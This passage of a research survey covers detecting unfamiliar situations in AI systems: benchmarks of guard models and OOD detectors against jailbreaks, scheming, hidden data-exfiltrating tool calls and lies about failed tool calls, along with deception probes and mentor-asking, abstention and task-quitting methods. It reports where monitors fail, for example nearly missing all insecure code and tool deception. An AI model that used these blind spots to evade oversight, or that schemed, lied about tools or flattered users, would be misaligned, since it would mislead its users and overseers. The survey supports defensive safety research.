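Detectors easily found faults that produced strange sensor readings. Delayed readings were much harder to detect because each was a normal reading from a few steps earlier. The hardest fault appeared only when the agent took one particular action, so the flight was normal the rest of the time. To catch 95% of the affected steps, the best detectors for these two faults would also have flagged 85% and 88% of normal steps, compared with 95% for random guessing.

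Small changes were hard to detect too. The next-state prediction method had an AUROC of 0.93 when every movement was 2.2 times its normal size, but only 0.61 when movements were 15% larger than normal.

The same method had the highest average AUROC, 0.87, so a developer who compared methods by AUROC alone would have chosen it, but it took 272 steps on average to raise an alarm. Its threshold was the highest score it had given to any held-out normal step, which kept false alarms rare but left most faults undetected for a long time. A method that summarised short stretches of each flight had a slightly lower average AUROC of 0.84 and needed only 49 steps. For the fault that made all movements larger, it raised an alarm after 27 steps, compared with 297 for the first method, and its AUROC was 0.90, compared with 0.93.

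These figures come from one game and one trained agent, and the benchmark does not measure whether an alarm would have prevented a crash. All nine faults also disturb either the sensor readings or the way the spacecraft responds, whereas moving the coin in CoinRun does neither. The agent's jumps still work, and a model trained to predict the next image could do so about as well as before while the agent runs past the coin. The nearest equivalent in LunarLander is the shuffled readings, where familiar values appear in unfamiliar combinations. But shuffling makes the readings jump about from one step to the next, which is easy to detect, while a moved coin stays in its new place.

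## Do detectors catch misbehaviour by language models in unfamiliar conversations?

Researchers who train an agent in CoinRun know which levels it has seen, so they know that a moved coin is new to it. A large language model first learns from internet text (pre-training), and is then trained further to shape how it answers people and what it refuses (post-training). A conversation missing from post-training may still resemble something in the pre-training text, so nobody can be as sure that it is new to the model.

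### Which distribution counts?

In *At the Edge of Understanding*, Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on simple stories that should contain no typos, so any typo was unfamiliar to it. They used a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to split the model's internal activity into recurring patterns. When every word contained a typo, nearly 30% more patterns became active than on clean text. Their unfamiliarity score rises when rare patterns are active or when the patterns together describe the activity poorly.

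Typos also made larger models less accurate. When 5% of the words in a set of exam questions contained a typo, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 67% to 51%, and that of OpenAI's GPT-5-thinking-nano fell from 91% to 86%. These models were almost certainly trained on many typos, because text from the internet is full of them, so an input can make a model less accurate even when it isn't new to the model.

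According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a language model's distribution includes the goals people set and how the model interacts with people and tools. A new tool can therefore create a shift even when the wording of every message looks ordinary.

Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) argue in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* that models learn which behaviour is acceptable mainly from post-training. If so, a kind of misbehaviour missing from the post-training data would count as unfamiliar for safety purposes, even if the pre-training data covered it.

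### The MOOD benchmark

Feng and colleagues built a benchmark called MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution) to test how well monitors catch misbehaviour in unfamiliar conversations. The most common monitor is a guard model, a classifier that judges whether a conversation is safe. Companies train their guard models on vast safety datasets, so a fair test would need several newly discovered kinds of failure, and later guard models would probably be trained on those too. The researchers instead trained their own guard models on data that left out certain known failures.

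The training set had 85,164 conversations. The prompts came from an existing dataset, a language model wrote responses with varying degrees of harmful intent, and another model judged how harmful each one was. The researchers then tested the guards on seven kinds of failure that they had kept out of the training set:

- **Jailbreaks:** the assistant complies with a prompt designed to get round its safety training.
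- **Missing tools:** the assistant pretends to have a tool, or claims that a failed tool call succeeded.
- **Hidden tool calls:** the assistant secretly uses a tool, for example to send a user's data to someone else.
- **Insecure code:** the assistant writes code with security flaws.
- **Scheming:** the assistant's written reasoning reveals a harmful aim and a plan to avoid detection.
- **Extreme sycophancy:** the assistant flatters users and supports their beliefs instead of answering truthfully.
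- **Controlling:** the assistant subtly pushes users towards actions that harm them.

For scheming, sycophancy and controlling, only the responses are unfamiliar, because the prompts come from the same source as the training data. To check whether any of the failures had leaked into the training data, the researchers had a language model look for each one in samples of that data. The model usually flagged less than 1% of conversations, but it flagged 7.8% for controlling. The researchers attribute most of the matches to the model's mistakes.

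They set each monitor's threshold so that it flagged 1% of safe conversations from the familiar distribution, then measured its recall on each kind of failure. To combine a guard with an OOD detector, they added the two scores:

S_combined(x) = S_guard(x) + λ S_OOD(x)

They chose the largest λ that did not reduce recall on familiar kinds of unsafe conversation, so the unfamiliar failures had no influence on the choice. In an invented example, suppose λ is 0.1, the guard alone raises an alarm above 0, and the combination raises one above 5:

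| Conversation | Guard score | Mahalanobis distance | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary and safe | −4 | 60 | 2.0 |
| Familiar kind of harm | 3 | 60 | 9.0 |
| Lie about a failed tool call | −3 | 95 | 6.5 |
| Harmless, but in a new language | −4 | 95 | 5.5 |

The guard alone misses the lie and the combination catches it. However, the combination also flags the harmless conversation.

### Results

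Feng and colleagues tested four types of OOD detector, which used perplexity, the Mahalanobis distance, an ensemble of guards, or a language model's own estimate of its certainty. They measured perplexity with a language model fine-tuned on the safe training conversations, and the distance with the guard's own internal features. The table shows recall with and without the first two detectors, for monitors based on Gemma 2 9B, a Google model with 9 billion parameters:

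| Kind of failure | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar unsafe conversations | 90.8% | 91.1% | 91.3% | 91.1% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
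| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Average | 38.8% | 43.1% | 44.8% | 45.7% |

The averages include the familiar unsafe conversations. Over the seven unfamiliar kinds alone, adding both detectors raised recall from 31.3% to 39.2%, so the monitor still missed about three in five failures.

The benefit also depends on how many false alarms developers accept. In a comparison of several thresholds, the best combination raised average recall from 44.1% to 56.3% at a 2% false positive rate. At 0.5%, it raised recall only from 33.7% to 36.0%.

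All these monitors almost completely missed insecure code and deception about tools. In one test conversation, a user asks for a playlist, the tool returns an error, and the assistant says the playlist is ready. In the training data, tool calls always succeeded and the conversations containing them were safe. Feng and colleagues explain that the guard generalised from this and treated all tool calls as safe. Like the CoinRun agent, the guard had learned a rule that worked throughout training but failed in a new situation.

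### Why the detectors help where they do

Perplexity is an average over the tokens in a conversation, so it detects misbehaviour best when many of them are unusual. Suppose a language model gives every ordinary token a probability of 1/4, which makes the perplexity 4. If half the tokens instead have a probability of 1/100, the perplexity rises to 20. If only one token in twenty is that improbable, the perplexity rises to 4.7, and normal variation between conversations could easily hide the difference. Sycophantic replies are full of unusual flattery, but a lie about a tool may take only a few words in a long and otherwise normal exchange.

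To understand the Mahalanobis detector, Feng and colleagues plotted the features of a larger guard, based on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. Familiar conversations lay mostly along a line from safe to unsafe. Sycophantic and controlling conversations lay near the same line, so the Mahalanobis distance added relatively little to the guard's own score. Insecure code and tool deception lay further away, and the distance improved recall most for these in relative terms. The absolute improvement was tiny, from zero to 3.2% for insecure code, compared with a rise from 32.0% to 54.2% for jailbreaks.

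The choice of features affected recall. With Gemma 2 9B, average recall was 44.8% when the distance used the guard's features at the last token, and 39.4% when it used those of the original pre-trained model. Feng and colleagues suggest that safety training makes the last token especially informative because the guard's verdict depends on it. They also warn that features can discard distinctions irrelevant to the training task, the weakness Li and colleagues found in image classifiers.

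An ensemble of five guards did slightly worse than a single one, with an average recall of 37.1%. The researchers used the highest of the five scores, hoping that at least one guard would flag an unfamiliar failure. But the scores were highly correlated, so the guards tended to miss the same conversations, much as reward models in an ensemble share errors.

### Larger guards and more varied training

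Adding detectors can improve a monitor as much as making it far larger. With Qwen2.5, a monitor with 1.5 billion parameters and both detectors had an average recall of 36.7%, while one with 32 billion parameters and no detectors had 36.0%. The larger monitor was better on some failures, catching 86% of the controlling conversations while the smaller one caught 74%. Adding detectors to the larger monitor raised its average recall to 43.5%. The results were less consistent for Gemma 2, where adding both detectors raised the 27-billion-parameter monitor's recall only from 40.4% to 40.8%. Feng and colleagues suspect that their training settings did not suit that model.

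Companies train guards on many more kinds of failure than MOOD's training set contains, so perhaps more variety would make the detectors unnecessary. To test this, the researchers added some of the test sets to the training data. A guard trained on one kind of tool deception became better at catching the other, but that could simply be because the two are similar. They therefore compared two ways of using the same extra data for each kind of failure:

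1. Train six separate guards, each with one of the other six kinds added, and count a failure as caught if any of them flags it.
2. Train a single guard with all six other kinds added.

The single guard and the six separate guards can both benefit from similarities between the failures, so if the single guard does better, the variety of the data must have helped. With Gemma 2 9B, the single guard had 82% recall on scheming, compared with 58% for the six separate guards. On hidden tool calls, recall was 41% for the single guard and 24% for the separate ones. On the other five kinds of failure, the single guard was at most a few points better, and on jailbreaks it was 7 points worse. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on varied data alone.

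That comparison probably understates the value of variety, because six guards that each flag 1% of safe conversations may together flag up to 6%. The single guard's average recall over the seven kinds was 51.8%, compared with 39.2% for the original guard with both detectors. Much of this advantage came from higher recall on tool deception and scheming. The single guard caught only 1.9% of insecure code.

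Meta's Llama Guard 3, which is already in use, has shown a similar weakness. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) reports that it flagged 85% of a curated set of violations but only 54% of attacks that hide instructions in material an agent reads. It wrongly blocked 9% of harmless cases in the first test and 10% in the second. Its good result on one kind of violation did not carry over to another, though nobody outside Meta can say exactly how unfamiliar the attacks were to it.

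### Harmless conversations in a new language

To measure false alarms, Feng and colleagues machine-translated 500 safe conversations into Swahili. The guard alone flagged none of them. With perplexity added, it flagged 10.9%, and with the Mahalanobis distance it flagged 98.4%. The threshold was still the one that flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations, so choosing it that way does not limit false alarms on safe but unfamiliar ones.

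When the researchers added just 20 Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the Mahalanobis detector, the share flagged fell to 7.6%, while average recall stayed at 44.8%. A small number of examples can have a large effect because the Mahalanobis distance depends on how much the familiar data vary in each direction. Suppose 40,000 familiar conversations have a variance of 0.01 in some direction, and Swahili ones lie 10 units away in that direction. Their Mahalanobis distance is 10/√0.01, or 100. Adding 20 of them to the familiar data raises the variance to about 0.06, which reduces the distance to about 41.

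The test included no harmful conversations in Swahili. The change would presumably make those look more familiar too, so the detector would depend more on the guard to recognise the harm.

Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) report much better results across languages in *Trust The Typical*. Their method uses no guard and no harmful examples. It compares a text's features with those of about 40,000 safe prompts and treats anything sufficiently unusual as a potential threat. Performance varied by less than 2% across more than 14 languages, although the training text was in English.

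This is compatible with the Swahili result because the two studies measured different things. Ganguly and colleagues took harmful examples from each benchmark and safe ones from the held-out part of their own collection. A detector that flagged every foreign language could therefore do well on harmful foreign text. Differences in style between the datasets could also have helped detection in English. More encouragingly, they report 75% fewer needless refusals than traditional methods on OR-Bench, a benchmark for excessive refusals.

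Whether a detector is practical may depend on how many harmless conversations are unfamiliar. Suppose an assistant has a million conversations a day and misbehaves in an unfamiliar way in 1,000 of them. At the rates for Gemma 2 9B, the guard alone would catch about 313 of these failures, and the guard with both detectors would catch about 392. Each monitor would also flag roughly 10,000 familiar, harmless conversations. If another 10,000 harmless conversations were as unfamiliar as the Swahili ones, the detectors would flag nearly all of those too. Adding the detectors would then catch 79 more failures but roughly double the false alarms.

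Feng and colleagues propose that developers add anomalies to the training data after checking that they are harmless. This would work better for a new language, which produces many similar alarms, than for a stream of unrelated anomalies. If developers added a harmful group by mistake, the detector would become less likely to flag it.

Developers could also choose a less sensitive signal. The researchers asked a general-purpose language model how certain it was that a conversation was acceptable. Adding this uncertainty score to the guard's score raised average recall to 41.2%, and the combined score flagged only 1.1% of the Swahili conversations. The uncertainty score alone had an average recall of only 10.3%.

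### Do answer probabilities reveal mistakes?

A language model's own output probabilities are another possible warning sign. A model is calibrated if these probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it gives with a probability of 0.8 are correct. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested 15 chat models on multiple-choice questions from five datasets, using the probability of the letter each model chose.

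Most of the models were badly overconfident, giving probabilities above 0.95 even on groups of questions where they were right only 60% of the time. More accurate models were not significantly better calibrated. This differs from base models, which have only been pre-trained. Plaut notes that the common finding of language models "knowing what they know" applies only to these.

In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) extended the comparison to open-ended questions. They sampled many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning, and used the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, but instruction training with reinforcement learning broke the calibration, as did having a model reason step by step before answering.

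They attribute the difference to what pre-training rewards. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and a model gives its preferred answer a probability of 0.7 on questions where it is right 60% of the time. Its average loss is −0.6 log 0.7 − 0.4 log 0.3, or about 0.696. Lowering the probability to 0.6 reduces the loss to 0.673, so pre-training should correct the overconfidence if the adjustment is easy to learn. Reinforcement learning optimises a different objective. When a model reasons step by step, it may also be unable to predict its final answer before it starts, which makes the adjustment hard to learn.

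Poorly calibrated probabilities can still be useful. If a model always gave 0.9 when right and 0.8 when wrong, a threshold of 0.85 would perfectly separate right answers from wrong ones. Plaut and colleagues found that the probabilities helped predict which answers were right, and that they generally predicted this better in more accurate models, with a correlation of 0.81.

They also let the models decline to answer when the probability was below a threshold, which they chose using only 20 labelled questions. A right answer earned 1 point, a wrong one lost 2, and declining earned nothing. Here are the results for five of the models, with scores per 100 questions:

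| Model | Accuracy | AUROC for right answers | Score, always answering | Score, allowed to decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 7B | 29% | 0.53 | −111.8 | −5.7 |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 67% | 0.60 | 1.3 | 4.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 68% | 0.76 | 2.5 | 27.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 81% | 0.83 | 42.5 | 52.0 |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 0.84 | 59.9 | 61.4 |

SOLAR and GPT-3.5 Turbo were about equally accurate, but GPT-3.5 Turbo gained far more from declining to answer because its probabilities better distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Falcon's probabilities were almost useless for this, and it improved mainly by declining to answer nearly every question.

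Plaut and colleagues used ordinary questions from well-known tests, and each answer was a single letter. They could not include OpenAI's reasoning models because those models' probabilities were not available. A low probability also suggests that an answer may be wrong, not that the model is misbehaving. For example, an assistant that has learned to report success after every tool call could assign a high probability to that report even when it is false.

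### Monitors aimed at deception

Some newer monitors check a model's internal activity for signs of deception. A probe is a simple classifier that takes this activity as input, and researchers train it on labelled examples, such as true and false statements. *Telling FIBS* (2026) compared probes with a monitor based on the language model Kimi K3. At a 1% false positive rate, the best probes flagged more of the steps an agent took after it began misbehaving. Their advantage was largest when the agent was a 397-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, at 25 to 28 percentage points.

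Probes still miss many cases when false alarms are strictly limited. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a probe that detected falsification by tool-using agents with an AUROC of 0.979. When the threshold allowed alarms on 2% of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8% of cases, but at 1% it caught only 18.9%.

Probes can also fail under distribution shift. In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026), probes trained only on neutrally worded examples stopped working after trivial changes of style, but probes trained on four styles also worked on new styles. The probes detected whether a model had been told to deceive, not whether its answer was false.

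For agents that use tools, *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) proposes a check that does not depend on whether the conversation is familiar. It traces every figure an agent reports to a result that a tool returned. A similar rule for claims of success could catch the assistant that announced a playlist after an error, because the tool's reply contradicts the announcement.

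## What should a system do once it detects an unfamiliar situation?

When a detector flags a situation as unfamiliar, the system needs an alternative to its normal policy. It can ask a mentor what to do, decline to act, abandon the task, or look for an action that is acceptable under every goal its training might have been meant to teach. Plaut argues for caution because a system can often reduce its uncertainty before a crucial decision rather than risk an irreparable error.

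### Why trial and error fails

Most learning algorithms with proven guarantees essentially try every action and keep what works. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) uses a problem called "Heaven or Hell" to show why this fails when mistakes are permanent. An agent has two actions. One leads to a state where it earns a reward of 1 at every later step, and the other leads to a state where it earns 0 forever. The agent can only guess which is which. Over 1,000 steps, an agent that guesses earns about 500 on average, while one that knows the answer earns about 1,000. The guesser still averages only half as much over a longer run.

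Researchers usually avoid this problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any error, for example because someone regularly resets it to its starting state. Others compare the agent only with the best it could still do from its current state. By that standard, an agent performs perfectly once all its remaining actions are equally bad. Neither approach suits a self-driving car, which can't make up for a crash by driving well afterwards.

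### Asking a mentor

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, let the agent learn from a mentor instead. At each step, the agent either acts on its own or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff μ for a step is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, meaning an irreparable error, given that none has happened yet. The agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe over T steps is the product

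μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

Small risks compound over many steps. An agent that is 99.9% safe at each step has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps safely. For a 99% chance, it would have to be about 99.999% safe at each step. The agent never observes these probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers.

The agent's regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's own, and this regret should approach zero as T grows. The number of questions should grow more slowly than T (sublinearly), so that the agent asks at a smaller and smaller share of steps. For example, an agent that asks √T questions asks at 10% of steps in a run of 100 steps, but at only 0.1% in a run of a million.

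The agent can only ask this rarely if an answer in one situation is also useful in similar ones. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption local generalisation:

|μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

The assumption is that if an agent copies what its mentor did in an earlier situation, the chance of catastrophe rises by at most L times the distance between the two situations, where L is a constant. For example, if a medical AI sees a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray and copies its mentor's decision about a 3 mm spot, and L is 0.1 per millimetre, this adds at most 0.01 to the risk. The assumption would fail if the danger jumped for any spot over 3 mm. In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues reply that a better encoding of the X-rays would then place the two spots far apart.

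Local generalisation alone does not make it safe for an agent to ask questions only rarely. The 2024 paper proves that, in the worst case, any agent that asks a sublinear number of questions is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing the safe action in one section does not help the agent identify it in the others.

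For example, suppose there are a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, and L is 1. At least 9,000 sections get no question, so the agent has to guess there and takes the risky action about 450,000 times. Each risky action adds an average 1 in 40,000 risk of catastrophe. The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, whereas a mentor who knows the safe actions would never cause one.

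Plaut and colleagues therefore also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. The class must have a finite VC dimension or Littlestone dimension, which are standard measures of how many different patterns of actions a class can produce. "Treat every spot above a certain size" is a simple class because the agent has only one number to learn. If only the VC dimension is finite, the situations must also be spread out enough that an adversary cannot choose each one exactly.

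### How the algorithm works

The algorithm in the 2025 paper repeats four steps:

1. A standard learning algorithm proposes an action based on the mentor's earlier answers.
2. The agent searches its stored situations for the nearest one in which the mentor took that same action.
3. If the distance is greater than a threshold ε, the agent asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action, and stores the situation with the answer.
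4. Otherwise, the agent takes the proposed action. It still asks at random occasionally, to give the learning algorithm more examples.

Most OOD detectors score only the input, but this check also depends on what the agent is about to do. Even if a situation resembles many earlier ones, the agent may still ask a question if the mentor never took that action in the earlier ones.

The proof multiplies the number of mistakes, meaning steps where the agent acts differently from the mentor, by the most risk each can add. The agent acts on its own only if the mentor took the same action in a situation no more than ε away, so by local generalisation, each mistake adds at most Lε to the risk. Standard results limit the number of mistakes to roughly T/k if the agent asks k random questions. The number of questions about unfamiliar situations is also limited, because about 1/εⁿ stored situations are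 enough to cover a bounded region with n dimensions.

Plaut and colleagues choose ε = T^(−1/(n+1)) and k = T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). With one dimension and L = 1, and ignoring constants and logarithms, this gives:

| Steps | ε | Random questions | Questions about unfamiliar situations | Mistakes | Most that each mistake adds to the risk | Total added risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
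| 100 million | 0.0001 | 1 million | 10,000 | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.01 |

The agent makes more mistakes in the longer run, but each one is much less serious. The share of steps on which it asks a question falls from 11% to 1%.

The 2025 paper extends the result to agents that must also earn rewards and whose actions affect which situations they meet later. Regret is now the difference between the mentor's total reward and the agent's. Plaut and colleagues split it into the loss from reaching worse states than the mentor would have, and the loss from taking worse actions in those states. They prove that the total is at most T + 1 times the bound on added risk. For the longer run in the table, this limit is about 1 million out of a possible 100 million, or 0.01 per step. Regret is therefore sublinear too, so the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's as the agent asks less and less often.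 To their knowledge, this is the first such guarantee for an agent that faces unlimited possible states, can make permanent mistakes and is never reset. The mentor need not be perfect, but the agent is only guaranteed to do nearly as well as the mentor.

### What the guarantee depends on

The guarantee requires the agent to measure the distance between situations perfectly, which Plaut and colleagues compare to having a perfect OOD detector. In the longer run in the table, the agent makes about 100 mistakes, each adding at most 0.0001 to the risk. If the distance measure wrongly treated even one of those situations as familiar, that mistake could make catastrophe certain. Real detectors often miss much more than 1% of unfamiliar inputs. In CoinRun, the distance measure would have to treat two screens as very different when only the coin has moved.

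The number of questions also depends heavily on the number of dimensions. With ten dimensions, again ignoring constants, an agent would ask a question at 43% of steps in a run of 100 million steps. The rate would fall to 1% only in a run of about 10⁴⁴ steps. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm is not ready for practical use, and suggest that giving the agent some data in advance could greatly reduce the number of questions.

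Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022), in *When to Ask for Help*, developed a more practical method for training robots. Their agent learns to detect and avoid states it can't leave without outside help, such as when a robot arm has pushed an object off a table, and asks for help if it enters one anyway. In simulated tasks, it needed less practice and fewer interventions than existing methods. Asking after the mistake still works here because a person can put the object back on the table, but it would be useless in Heaven or Hell.

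### Abstaining when nobody can help

Sometimes no mentor is available. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that has already learned a task policy. At each step, the agent can commit by following that policy or abstain by following a safe fallback policy. Abstaining always earns 0, while committing earns at most 1 but can lose any amount. An agent that abstains does not find out what committing would have earned, so it can't learn by always abstaining.

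In the model, an input's unfamiliarity is its distance from one fully familiar point, where committing earns a positive reward. The reward for committing is smooth, meaning it changes by at most L per unit of distance. If committing earns 0.5 at the familiar point and L is 0.1, it must earn at least 0.2 at a distance of 3, but could earn as little as −1.5 at a distance of 20.

Liaw and Plaut first prove that exploring without regard to distance can lead to infinite expected loss. Suppose an input lies at a distance of 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the average distance, so the average is infinite. If the reward falls steadily with distance, committing once, on the first input, is enough to make the expected loss infinite. Standard algorithms that start by trying every action once are exposed to this loss.

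They also prove that caution can't help if every input is very unfamiliar. If all T inputs lie at a distance of T, a single commitment could lose about LT, while an agent that never commits could miss out on a total reward of T. The agent has no safe way to find out which is worse.

Between these extremes, their algorithm works as follows:

1. Draw a trusted region with a radius of ln T around the familiar point, and always abstain outside it.
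2. Divide the region into small cubes, called bins, with sides of length T^(−1/(n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions.
3. Commit in each bin until there is enough evidence that the average reward there is negative, then abstain in that bin permanently.

The radius is 6.9 for a run of 1,000 steps and 13.8 for a run of a million. It grows with the planned length of the run, not as the agent gains experience. The agent can lose at most about L times the radius by committing once inside the region. With L = 1, that loss is about 14 in a run of a million steps, and later gains can make up for it.

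The agent gives up on a bin when the sum of three numbers is negative: the average reward it has observed there, a margin of error, and the most the reward can vary within the bin. For example, suppose the average is −0.5 after 25 commitments, the margin is 0.6 and the variation is 0.1. The total is 0.2, so the agent keeps committing. After 100 commitments with the same average, the margin has halved to 0.3 and the total is −0.1, so the agent stops. The agent therefore accepts some losses within the trusted region to learn.

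Liaw and Plaut prove that regret, now measured against the best possible choices, is sublinear for any fixed distribution of inputs. But the guarantee can take a very long time to become useful. Even in one dimension, and ignoring constants, the main term in their upper bound on average regret is 1.9 per step after a million steps. Always abstaining would give a regret of at most 1 per step, so the bound is still uninformative. After a billion steps, the term falls to 0.43.

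The agent also loses any reward it could have earned outside the trusted region. If the share of inputs beyond a distance r is 1/r, the agent abstains on 7% of inputs because they fall outside this region over a million steps, and on 3.6% over a trillion steps.

The proof requires independent inputs from one fixed distribution, which real agents rarely have. The smoothness assumption can fail too. A phone and a bar of chocolate wrapped in foil may look almost the same to a cleaning robot, but throwing away the phone is much worse. The agent also has to know L and how noisy its rewards are. The model also does not fit errors that kill someone. Liaw and Plaut acknowledge that no error in it is permanent in an absolute sense, because a long enough run can make up for any loss.

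### Quitting a task

A language-model agent can also stop when a task looks too risky. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 12 language models on ToolEmu, a benchmark of 144 tasks in which another language model simulates the tools, including bank accounts, smart locks and medical records. The users' requests are harmless but leave out something important, and the simulator is set up so that the agent is likely to make careless mistakes.

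In one task, a user asks the agent to withdraw all their Bitcoin to the address saved in a note, but the note contains two addresses. With an ordinary prompt, the agent sends the money to the first address. With a "simple quit" prompt, which only mentions that quitting is allowed, the agent notices the ambiguity but sends the money anyway. With a "specified quit" prompt, which lists when the agent must quit, it stops and asks the user to confirm the address.

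The specified prompt tells the agent to quit if every possible next action might cause harm, or if it needs more information to act safely. It tells the agent to continue if it has a definitely safe action or can safely find out more. To avoid tailoring the prompt to the benchmark, the team asked a researcher who knew nothing about ToolEmu or the experiment to write it.

A language model scored each attempt for safety and helpfulness from 0 to 3. On average, the specified prompt raised safety by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by 0.03. The simple prompt raised safety by only 0.17 and lowered helpfulness by 0.01. Here are the results for six of the models, comparing the ordinary prompt with the specified one:

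| Model | Tasks quit | Safety, ordinary | Safety, specified | Helpfulness, ordinary | Helpfulness, specified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | 1.01 | 2.22 | 1.05 | 1.03 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 0.89 | 1.87 | 1.16 | 0.85 |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 1.78 | 2.11 | 1.96 | 1.91 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 35% | 0.88 | 1.30 | 1.05 | 0.92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2% | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

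The average changes differed between proprietary and open models. The six proprietary models gained 0.64 in safety and lost about 0.10 in helpfulness, while the six open ones gained about 0.15 in safety and 0.04 in helpfulness.

An agent that quit every task immediately would get the full safety score of 3, because it would make no risky tool calls. Helpfulness is therefore the more informative measure, and it fell surprisingly little. Claude 4 Sonnet quit nearly three quarters of the tasks and was almost as helpful as before. Bonagiri and colleagues suggest that agents mostly quit tasks they would have failed anyway. However, every task in the benchmark was designed to include a risk, so the results don't show how often the prompt would make an agent quit an ordinary task for no reason.

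The experiment also lacked an important control, a prompt telling the agent to be safe without mentioning quitting. Plaut, a co-author, points out that such a prompt might have worked just as well, and plans to test one. The published scores suggest that quitting does not explain the whole effect. Quitting a task can raise its safety score by at most 3 points. Llama 3.3 70B quit 2.1% of the tasks, so quitting could have raised its average by at most 0.06, but the average rose by 0.115. GPT-5's average rose by 0.33, and quitting could have added at most 0.35, so quitting could explain the whole gain only if nearly every task it quit would otherwise have scored zero. The rest of the improvement may have come from the agents acting more carefully in the tasks they completed, or from chance.

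This method relies on the model's own judgement of risk, whereas the algorithms for asking and abstaining use a measure of unfamiliarity. That judgement worked when the problem was visible in the text, as in a note with two addresses, but it might not lead a model with a proxy goal to quit.

### Keeping several candidate rewards

An agent may be able to continue if it can find an action that is acceptable under every plausible goal. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with Alice, an engineer who builds a robot to travel to a target. She writes a reward that favours dirt paths over grass. She doesn't anticipate that the robot might encounter lava, and there is none in training.

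In inverse reward design, the robot treats Alice's reward as evidence of what she wants, not as a complete definition. Rewards that would have led to the same behaviour in training remain about equally plausible. If w is a list of candidate weights for the different terrains and w̃ is the list Alice wrote, then

P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × e^(β w·φ̃) / Z(w)

Here φ̃ records how much of each terrain the robot crosses in training if it follows Alice's reward, and β reflects how good the robot assumes Alice is at designing rewards. The term Z(w) prevents a candidate from becoming more plausible just because it gives high rewards to all behaviour. Training contains no lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero whatever reward the robot follows. The lava weight therefore has no effect on e^(β w·φ̃) or Z(w), and the robot can learn nothing about lava from Alice's reward.

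In their experiments, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used rewards of +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. Suppose two routes to the target each cross two squares of dirt. One also crosses two squares of grass, and the other crosses two squares of lava. The robot considers three equally likely rewards for a square of lava: 0, −5 and +5. The total rewards are:

| Route | Lava worth 0 | Lava worth −5 | Lava worth +5 | Average | Worst case |
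|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over grass | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Over lava | 1.2 | −8.8 | 11.2 | 1.2 | −8.8 |

A robot that takes Alice's reward literally, with nothing for lava, drives over the lava. Being uncertain about lava does not help if the robot maximises the average, because the average still favours that route. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot choose the route ξ with the best worst case:

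ξ* = argmax_ξ min_i w_i·φ(ξ)

Here φ(ξ) records how much of each terrain the route crosses. This robot takes the route over grass.

A stricter version finds the worst case separately for each square. Suppose one candidate gives −5 for lava and +5 for ice, while another gives +5 for lava and −5 for ice. A route that crosses one square of each totals 0 under both candidates. The stricter version counts −5 for each square, so the route gets −10. This version was much more reliable in the experiments, probably because the robot considers only a limited sample of candidates, and a single candidate rarely has the worst value for every terrain.

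The researchers designed the reward for maps with 70% dirt and 30% grass, then tested the robot on maps where 5% of the squares were lava. The robot reliably avoided lava when it had a separate signal for each type of terrain. In a harder version, it received only 50 numbers describing each square, none of which directly indicated lava. It did about as well when the reward was fitted directly to those numbers, but worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

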